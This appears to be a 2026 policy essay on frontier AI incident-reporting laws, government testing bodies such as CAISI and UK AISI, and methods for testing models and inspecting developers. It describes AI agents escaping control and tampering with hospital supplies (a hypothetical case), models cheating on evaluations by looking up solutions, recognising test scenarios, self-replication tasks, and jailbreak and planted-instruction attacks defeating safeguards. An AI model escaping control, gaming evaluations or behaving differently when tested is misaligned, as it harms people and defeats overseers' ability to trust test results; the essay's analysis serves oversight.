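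Under SB 53, the company does not have to file an incident report with the state on 3 March because, although it has lost control of a frontier model, it knows of no injuries, the damage is far below $1bn, and the agent did not deceive anyone at the company. The state might read about the escape in the next quarterly summary, if the company had assessed it as a catastrophic risk. The injury makes the escape a critical safety incident, which the company must report within 15 days of 12 March. The Office of Emergency Services could therefore hear as late as 27 March about an agent that had been tampering with hospital supplies. New York uses the same definition but a shorter deadline, so its office would hear by 15 March.

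If the FRONTIER Act were in force instead, the loss of control alone would require a report. The company would have 72 hours from when it knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, so its report would be due by noon on Saturday 6 March. Federal officials and any state attorneys general who had opted in would learn of the escape before the company knew that anyone was hurt, perhaps in time to warn other hospitals.

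In this example, New York's 72-hour deadline brings the report forward by 12 days compared with California's 15-day deadline, and the FRONTIER Act's broader definition brings it forward by another nine days. Only the broader definition would require a report of an escape that never hurt anyone. A report written within 72 hours will contain mistakes, but the company can correct it later under all three texts.

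### How reporting fails

The first weakness is vague definitions. The American texts do not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that it never lost control of an agent it could still have switched off. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another federal proposal, notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and that the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later. Officials could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of incidents that must always be reported, such as a model entering a computer system that neither its developer nor its user had permission to use.

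A broader definition brings in more reports for government staff to read. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident information among the choices California must make at the start. If an office received 100 reports a month and its two analysts each needed a day per report, they would read about 40 and fall further behind every month. Sorting reports by severity on arrival would at least let the analysts read the hospital case before a harmless glitch.

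SB 53 requires the state to review developers' incident reports, but not their quarterly summaries of the risks from using models internally. Those summaries may contain the earliest warnings, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review both.

The hardest problem is a company that avoids finding out about incidents. In all three American texts, the reporting deadline depends on what the developer has discovered or has reason to believe. If a company keeps poor logs, it may never discover anything, and its deadline never starts. OpenAI missed warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, so even a 72-hour deadline might not have produced an early report. A shorter deadline could make matters worse if managers responded by monitoring less.

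Lawmakers can weaken this incentive by requiring developers to look for incidents as well as report them. A developer could have to keep its agents' logs for a year, check them on a fixed schedule, and file a report even when it found nothing, stating how many runs it had checked and how. An official could then ask why a company with a million agent runs had examined only a hundred. The time allowed for reporting an incident could also start when a reasonably careful company would have noticed it.

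Employees can also alert the government to problems that a company would rather not know about. OpenAI's staff reportedly had concerns before the breach, which suggests that employees may know things their managers would rather not report. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Larger developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation.

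But this protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on a product team who saw an agent escape would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, but an escape on the scale of the Hugging Face case may not break SB 53, even if the company does not disclose it. The FRONTIER Act would let the engineer report in confidence, but it has no section to prevent retaliation if managers found out who made the report. Extending the protection to everyone who works on a developer's models, including contractors, would fix this and place little burden on a company that does not retaliate.

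### Secrets and cost

Companies object that detailed reports could expose valuable secrets. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, and the public has some reason to share it, because publishing a company's methods could help its rivals catch up, which might make the race to develop AI more dangerous.

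This is a good argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against telling the government. The FRONTIER Act lets a company redact its public documents but requires it to send the Under Secretary a full copy. SB 53 only requires the company to describe and justify its redactions and keep the full text for five years, so California's officials may see no more than the public does. If they received the full text, they could judge whether the company was hiding trade secrets or embarrassing information.

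Government files can leak, however, and a collection of reports on how each developer's defences had failed would be very useful to an attacker. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act therefore restrict sensitive reports to staff with a specific need to know. Officials can also ask for less, since they need to know what an agent did, how long it went unnoticed and whom it affected, but rarely how the company trained it.

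The other objection is the burden on companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry complaints about audits and data-sharing in an earlier federal draft. Reporting an incident takes much less work. California's form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Companies that operate in several states can reasonably object to filling in several forms, but New York has copied California's definitions, and SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead.

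The larger expense is keeping and searching the logs. Companies tend to spend too little on this unless required to, and the rule is largely meant to make them spend more. Cost is a stronger objection to vague rules, because a company that cannot tell which incidents it must report has to pay lawyers to examine every odd entry in its logs. Clear examples of reportable incidents would save the company money and make a failure to report harder to excuse.

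## Building technical expertise in government and the legislature

Reports from developers are useful only if someone in government can judge them. Suppose a developer tells an official that its new agent took no unauthorised action in 1,000 test runs. A statistician would point out that the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because the 95% upper bound after *n* independent trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. If customers start a million runs a day, the agent could overstep in about 3,000 of them. An AI specialist would also ask whether the model could tell that the runs were tests, and whether the tasks resembled customers' work.

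No single expert can answer all such questions. A machine-learning engineer can spot a badly built test, but it may take a security specialist to say whether a test environment would contain the model, and a biologist to say whether an answer about a virus is dangerous. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, add that governing AI systems in use also takes officials, lawyers and auditors. A legislature needs fewer of these people because it does not test models itself, but it still needs some to help it write the law and question those who do the testing.

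### Advice for lawmakers

The US Congress once had its own technical office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to explain complex technologies to its members. Committee heads requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, the office produced some 750 reports in 23 years. Some were quick responses, and others were long analyses that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The committee that requested a report received the full text, and every member of Congress could read a summary.

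The OTA worked for lawmakers rather than for the president or a company, and its board made it harder to dismiss as partisan, but Congress still stopped funding it in 1995. Republicans had won control of Congress the year before, and Newt Gingrich, the new speaker of the House, was leading a push for smaller government. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it could revive it by funding it again. The OTA cost $22m a year when it lost its funding, about $45m in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100m a year.

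The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken over part of the OTA's work. Its science and technology team, set up in 2019, has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but does not fully replace the OTA. The Congressional Research Service also prepares briefings on request.

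Fellowships supply more specialised help. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts in both Congress and federal agencies. These schemes can bring in a knowledgeable person within months, and some fellows stay in government. But an office may lose its only AI expert when a fellowship ends, and critics say the schemes too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks they do more good than harm but asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise it could hire.

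Demand for advice on AI legislation is high. State legislators had already introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 when Transformer counted them, and one federal draft, the Great American AI Act, ran to nearly 270 pages. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, says congressional staff come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI.

Companies are happy to advise legislators. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $48.5m on lobbying in the previous year, more than the last annual budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in today's money, although much of that lobbying concerned other subjects. A company's briefing may be accurate, but the company chooses what to leave out, and a legislative adviser can tell a member what is missing.

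Germany never closed its equivalent of the OTA, and that office published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out, so a technical office can work quickly enough to be useful on AI. Before a vote on the FRONTIER Act, for example, a revived OTA could explain on one page, without testing a model, which incidents the bill would cover that the state laws would miss.

### Three testing bodies

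Examining the models themselves requires a different kind of office, usually in the executive branch. The United States has CAISI, the United Kingdom has UK AISI, and the European Union has the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $15m in 2026 | About $80m to $90m, before an increase announced in October 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
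| Staff | 20 to 30 | More than three times as many as CAISI | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff |
| Pay | Federal scale, usually capped at $195,200 before bonuses | Exempt from the usual civil service limits | EU staff scales |
| Legal basis | No law of its own | A directorate of a government department, with no regulatory powers | The EU AI Act |
| Answers to | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The European Commission |
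| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | The Commission can demand it |

Published comparisons of the American and British budgets differ mainly in what they count as American funding. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI has about $15m this year, and UK AISI has almost six times as much. The $15m consists of $10m from Congress and half of a two-year $10m loan from a federal technology fund. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10m, about one-eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI has $80m to $90m a year. The $10m figure is the better guide to how many permanent staff CAISI can afford, because the loan lasts only two years.

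The funding gap between UK AISI and CAISI is about to widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises UK AISI another £120m, or $161m according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. If spread over three years, it would add about $54m a year, more than three times CAISI's current budget.

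The British institute also seems to get more done. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. This is only suggestive, because the companies write these documents and CAISI may have reported its findings privately. UK AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. It has gained this influence without the power to compel developers to do anything.

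The EU AI Office, by contrast, has a firm legal basis but less certain capacity. Prabhakar and colleagues explain that it shares enforcement with the rest of the Commission and with institutions in the member states, so the system depends on coordination and adequate resources. The Office has more staff than CAISI, but many of them are not engineers, which could limit how well it can use its right to inspect models.

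### How many specialists the money buys

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring technical experts. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, puts the usual ceiling on federal salaries at $195,200, or $250,600 including bonuses. The median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. Recruits from industry usually also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. That rule protects the government from conflicts of interest, but it is a heavy burden for someone whose savings are mostly in a former employer's stock.

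Based on CAISI's own figures, if it has 25 employees and $15m, it has $600,000 per employee. Someone paid the usual maximum salary costs about $250,000 if benefits add 30%, which leaves $350,000 for computing power, support and other expenses. If Congress let CAISI pay salaries of $500,000, pay and benefits would come to $650,000, and each specialist would cost about $1m with the same $350,000 for other expenses.

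| Annual budget | Specialists at $600,000 each | Specialists at $1m each |
|---|---:|---:|
| $10m (appropriation for 2026) | 17 | 10 |
| $15m (including the loan) | 25 | 15 |
| $20m (bill in the House) | 33 | 20 |
| $50m (lower figure from the America First Policy Institute) | 83 | 50 |
| $100m (Great American AI Act) | 167 | 100 |

These estimates are rough, because a larger office could share some costs and might also run more expensive tests. Still, they show that $20m would pay for only about eight more specialists than CAISI has now. To match industry salaries, CAISI would have to shrink.

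Testing new models could occupy half of CAISI's 25 people. Suppose six developers each release four important models a year, and six people need four weeks to examine each one. That comes to 576 weeks of work, or about 13 people working 46 weeks a year. The other 12 would have to do everything else. The America First Policy Institute lists six tasks that the commerce secretary gave CAISI in June 2025 and 15 more from the White House's AI Action Plan, including helping to write security standards for data centres and organising a hackathon. With $100m, CAISI could double the size of each testing team and still have about 140 people for other work.

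Congress has moved slowly towards giving CAISI more resources. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032, though the money would still need a separate appropriation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100m, then withdrew the proposal. According to Transformer, a House rule stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20m. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

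People across the political spectrum support giving CAISI more money. The America First Policy Institute wants it to receive $50m to $100m a year, and OpenAI has also asked for a stronger centre. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured more than $20m. The main obstacle in June was procedural, and nobody at the meeting could say exactly how much CAISI needed.

The government could also hire in other ways. In December 2025 the administration announced the US Tech Force, which plans to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years each. It drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, so low pay evidently does not deter everyone. The America First Policy Institute proposes adding a reserve whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. This could help agencies use AI, but it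 suits oversight poorly because a reservist might have to examine a model made by their employer or a rival. Agencies can avoid most of this conflict by borrowing staff from universities and non-profits under an existing scheme that lets them share the cost.

### What happened to CAISI in 2026

CAISI's experience this year shows that a small group of good specialists can lose much of its usefulness without losing its budget. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's director, and the White House removed him after four days. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* attributes the removal to his ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a web page about CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

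In June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. Officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. Others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

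CAISI also had little say in the government's biggest decision about a model. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and later pressed for a way to restore access. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, in which the tests seem to have had little influence.

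Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. By 8 November, CAISI still had no permanent director. Arvind Raman, who runs its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was doing both jobs.

The White House meanwhile became more closely involved with CAISI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to ABC News, two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

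The administration has a reasonable case for the move. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decision-makers. The dispute over Mythos and Fable supports this, since the testers had evidence and others decided without giving it much weight. The commerce secretary himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. Some outsiders also hope that a closer connection to the president will bring CAISI more prominence and money.

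Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts to do the work. Because publication has halted, outsiders cannot easily check whether officials have altered or buried any findings. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and having its own technical staff would help it judge the answer.

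A government's AI testers can both advise its leaders and publish their assessments. On 29 November, UK AISI's two directors wrote to warn the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could improve faster than people's ability to control it. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked them to publish the letter, and he discussed its warning with a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The directors wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also admitted that they were highly uncertain about where AI was heading, which a committee needs to know as much as the warning.

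The British arrangement depends on goodwill too. According to its own pages, the AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, so ministers control its money and its place in government. Burnham chose to have the letter published, but a later prime minister could keep the next one private.

### Where to put the experts

The US government could keep CAISI at NIST. NIST specialises in measurement, which is a large part of testing, and it does not regulate companies, so developers may speak to its staff more freely. But NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth, so the department would not welcome a bad test result for a leading American company.

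Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, the Department of War or the State Department. The Department of Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A security department would be well placed to study stolen models and cyberattacks, but it might take less interest in an agent that deletes a customer's records or sends the police a false tip. It would probably also classify more of its work.

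A separate agency would have its own budget and a director whom Congress could question directly, but it would take time to set up. As a compromise, the Great American AI Act would keep CAISI in the Commerce Department but move it out of NIST, and have it license the private organisations that audit developers. The bill that the House Science Committee approved would only order a study of such a move.

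A president can act faster alone than through legislation. In October, Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Such a group can bring departments together within days, but the next president can dissolve it just as quickly.

A law would give CAISI more security and might attract people who don't want to join an office that could be closed. But Congress could still withdraw its funding, as it did with the OTA, while leaving the law in place. A legal footing also doesn't ensure that anyone listens to a tester. Lawmakers could add more specific protections, such as a fixed term for the director, a duty to publish, and multi-year funding. They could also require the president to explain any dismissal to Congress, as the law already does for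 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. That protection is imperfect, since Trump dismissed a group of them in January 2025 without the required notice.

The case for keeping test results secret is stronger for some subjects than for others. ABC News contrasts CAISI with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. A detailed account of how a model helped someone design a weapon could be much more useful to a criminal than crash results are. Findings about misbehaviour are usually more like crash results, since an attacker would learn little from how often an agent exceeds its instructions. CAISI could publish its main conclusions about each model and send dangerous details only to officials and congressional staff with security clearance. The America First Policy Institute suggests a similar division, with a classified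 annex, for CAISI's reports on international competition.

### Depending on the companies

CAISI and UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Testers know that a company that dislikes one report could offer less time or a more restricted version of the next model, so they may soften their wording without being asked. The Next Web likewise notes that CAISI relies on the goodwill of the companies it examines. Joint research creates a similar difficulty. UK AISI's expanded research partnership with Google DeepMind should teach its staff a lot, but they may later have to criticise their partner's work.

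Public bodies can also depend on companies for resources. Britain is spending £100m on a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered it up to £200m in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from UK AISI and does not oversee either company, so the gift may be harmless. But a testing body that accepted credits on that scale could not be sure they would continue after an unfavourable report. It would be safer for the government to pay for the computing power its testers use.

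Technical staff are hard to separate from the industry, because most people who have trained a frontier model did so at a company. Paul Christiano, for example, led OpenAI's work on aligning its models before he became CAISI's head of AI safety. Someone with that background knows which questions a developer would rather avoid, but may also have friends at the company or hope to work there again. Governments can bar employees from decisions about their former employers and make them wait before joining a company they have tested, but each restriction deters some recruits.

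Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, would have been in charge of testing Anthropic's models, and this conflict of interest is a possible defence of his removal. But recusing him from decisions about Anthropic would have resolved the conflict, and CAISI employed a former OpenAI manager in a senior post. Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If so, the government was acting on a quarrel with one company, and other experts from that company may now hesitate to apply.

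Regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee, can begin with the duties the body is given. The America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to evaluate models, but also to be a "front door" through which companies can ask for deregulation, and to oppose foreign rules that hurt American developers. An office with these duties would have to both help companies and look for their faults. If its director's success depended on the industry's growth, the search for faults would probably suffer.

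Another possible sign is a government that lets companies write the standards. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's work on AI, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. This could draw on knowledge the government lacks, but it would also increase the government's need for its own experts to judge whether the industry's standards were strict enough.

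Companies' support for CAISI does not prove that they have captured it. OpenAI may want a stronger CAISI because it values competent testing, or because it prefers one federal tester to many state regulators. Lawmakers could learn more by asking CAISI how many unfavourable findings it has published, how often companies have refused it access, what it changed after showing a company a draft, and how many of its staff have left for companies they tested. CAISI could answer these questions without revealing trade secrets.

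Government experts can also gather some evidence without asking a company. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) recommends collecting conversations that users have posted publicly and searching them for signs that an AI system deceived or defied someone. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents this way. Bollinger and colleagues want such monitoring funded from outside the industry, and they concede that companies hold much of the most revealing data, such as internal logs. Officials can still use public conversations to decide which logs to request. If 40 users described the same agent ignoring an instruction to stop, a specialist could request the records of those sessions and check the developer's explanation against them.

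## Testing models and inspecting companies

Users' complaints can show officials where an agent may be misbehaving. Officials have to test the model to learn how often it misbehaves, and inspect the company to learn whether it made a serious effort to prevent this. Governments have had much more practice testing models than inspecting the companies that develop them.

### How a government tests a model

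Testers first agree on access with the developer, as CAISI did with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreement has to settle which version the testers get and for how long, whether they can switch off its safeguards, and who will see the results. Testers need no agreement if the weights are public, so CAISI could evaluate three open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025.

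The next step is to choose which dangers to look for. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* divides the danger from agents used inside AI companies into means (what harmful things they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR combined its own tests with non-public information from the companies, and concluded that such agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Testers can assess means by giving agents hard tasks, and motive by putting them in situations that tempt them to misbehave. Opportunity depends on the company's own defences, which testers cannot judge from the model alone.

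Testers then turn each danger into tasks that they can score. In 2025 UK AISI published RepliBench, which measures whether an agent could copy itself onto computers that its developer does not control. It has 86 tasks of 20 types, such as obtaining computing power and stealing model weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types, and on nine when given the hardest versions. UK AISI judged that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, because a model that can do most of the steps may still fail to copy itself.

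Good tasks require specialist knowledge and must stay out of the models' training data. CAISI turned to a private company, Scale, for a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It should help government agencies judge the risk from a model, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which uses the centre's newer name. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has also launched a platform that grades models on exclusive data.

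Testers run each task several times because a model can act differently on each attempt. In April 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed all 32 steps in three attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded company.

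Testers ideally run a model both with and without its safeguards, because a refusal to answer a question about weapons doesn't show whether the model could answer it if someone got past the safeguards. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

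The important safeguards against misbehaviour are often outside the model. Suppose an agent attempts 20 unauthorised actions in 1,000 runs, and the company's monitoring software blocks 18 of them. Testers who ran the agent only with the monitor on would see two failures and might conclude that the model was well behaved. If they also ran it with the monitor off, they would learn that the model misbehaves ten times as often as the first test suggested, and that the monitor blocks 90% of the attempts. They could then warn any business planning to use the model without the monitor.

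### Judging and reporting the results

A good score may only mean that the test was too easy. In January 2025 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, studied how often planted instructions could trick an agent into doing something harmful. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time. After the testers designed new attacks for that model, the best one worked 81% of the time. Allowing the attacker 25 tries instead of one also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% to 80%.

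Testers also have to check what the agent did, as well as whether it finished the task. CAISI has found models cheating on evaluations, for example by looking up published solutions to hacking challenges online. An automatic grader that checked only the final answer would count this as skill and miss the cheating, which may be the more useful finding for an official concerned with misbehaviour.

The testers then report the problems to the developer and, ideally, test again after the repairs. In September 2025, OpenAI described one such exchange, in which CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with planted instructions could take control of the agent's session about half the time and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The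 case shows that voluntary testing can work very well when the developer wants the results, as OpenAI did because the flaws endangered its own customers.

Repeated testing can make safeguards stronger. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. Even so, they defeated the safeguards of every system they tested. A retest should include new attacks, since a developer may have blocked only the ones that the testers reported.

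### What a clean result can rule out

If testers run an agent 300 times and it never misbehaves, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 1%, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting through every run without misbehaving. They cannot rule out any lower rate. If people use the agent ten million times a day, a 1% rate means 100,000 failures a day.

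The same calculation for *n* clean runs gives an exact limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which the 3/*n* rule approximates.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at ten million uses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

The number of runs in the last row is hard to reach. If each run took an hour, testers with 30 days would have to keep more than 4,100 copies of the agent running around the clock. At $2 a run, testing for a single kind of failure in a single model would cost $6m, or two-fifths of CAISI's annual budget. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on the harm, since ten break-ins a day would be a national scandal but ten misfiled emails a day would bother few people.

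Testers need fewer runs if they know when an agent is likely to fail. Suppose an agent loses part of its instructions in 5% of ordinary runs, misbehaves in 20% of those, and never misbehaves otherwise. It then misbehaves in 1% of ordinary runs overall, so a test of 300 ordinary runs has a 5% chance of missing the problem. Sixty runs with missing instructions would almost certainly reveal it. But testers first have to think of testing that condition, and the best place to find it is the developer's logs of past failures.

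The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks with ten trivial variations each, and the agent treats the variations alike, the testers effectively have 30 results and can rule out only rates above about 10%.

A model that recognises tests makes this problem worse. Suppose it recognises 270 of the 300 runs as tests and behaves well in those, regardless of how it would behave elsewhere. Only the other 30 runs provide evidence of its ordinary conduct, so the limit is again about 10%, and the testers may not know which 30 they are. If the model recognises every run, even three million clean results could provide no evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

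UK AISI studied whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage. However, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 could distinguish test scenarios from real use when asked to. This makes the clean result less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, although it does not mean that these models were hiding anything. Testers can build scenarios from real work, and compare runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. They can also check the results against logs from real use, which only the company has.

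### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), that gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

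Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Through it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. The 30 days are counted back from the release to these partners, not from the public release. The order does not authorise officials to require a licence or approval for any model.

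The White House announced in early August that the framework was complete but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. People briefed on the framework described some of its contents to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though it does not clearly define either. The government would keep each model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

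There is a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, since developers could train their models to pass them and criminals could learn from the tasks. Secrecy about the definitions, the deadlines and who makes decisions is harder to justify. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A coalition from the left and right asked for publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. The companies that helped shape the rules may therefore be the only ones able to plan for them.

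The scheme is voluntary, but a company may find it awkward to refuse. In June the White House publicly urged Meta to join other developers in submitting models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. This pressure works only on companies that want something from the US government, so it has little effect on Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who thinks the framework was never the right tool for models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The government can test those models once their weights are public, but that is too late for problems to be fixed before release.

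The scheme has a narrower purpose than catching misbehaviour. The classified benchmarks measure a model's ability to hack, which is one of its "means" in METR's terms. That ability matters because a model that cannot hack cannot break into an outside company's systems by mistake. But a weaker model can still send false evidence to the police, and its benchmark results would give officials no reason to examine it. The timing is also a weakness, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during the developers' own tests, and a review of nearly finished models would often come after such tests had begun. To prevent accidents during those tests, officials would have to examine how the company runs them.

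### Looking inside the company

An inspector usually starts with documents. Suppose a developer requires its teams to confirm in writing, before each security test, that the model cannot reach the internet. The inspector picks 40 tests at random and asks for the confirmations. If 10% of all tests lacked one, there would be about a 1.5% chance that the sample included none of those tests, so an inspector can learn a lot about a routine procedure from 40 files. The inspector should also compare the company's list of tests with its computing records, because a team that skipped the confirmation may also have left the test off the list.

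Documents rarely show why someone ignored a warning, so inspectors have to interview people, including the engineers who ran the test and the managers who set the deadline. Interviewing them separately makes it easier to notice when their accounts differ. Staff may still hesitate to criticise their employer, so interviews work better if the law protects what they tell inspectors.

Besides staging escapes, an inspector can test the company's monitoring software directly. In an October 2026 review, METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. An official could not have found such gaps by reading the company's safety framework.

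A short visit may not give inspectors enough data. METR separately investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents and planned to spend two days at the company. The data turned out to be too limited, and OpenAI invited METR back twice to review more and run further experiments. A public inspector would need a legal right to return, rather than depending on the company's invitation as METR did.

One solution is to station inspectors at the company permanently. A resident inspector can attend the meeting where managers decide to shorten a test, and can ask about an odd log entry the same day. As Fudenberg and Koh suggest, residents could also reveal sooner that a company was secretly speeding up. But residents would see valuable secrets and might come to think like the people they work beside. Assigning two residents to each of six developers would also take about half of CAISI's current staff.

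### What reactor inspectors missed

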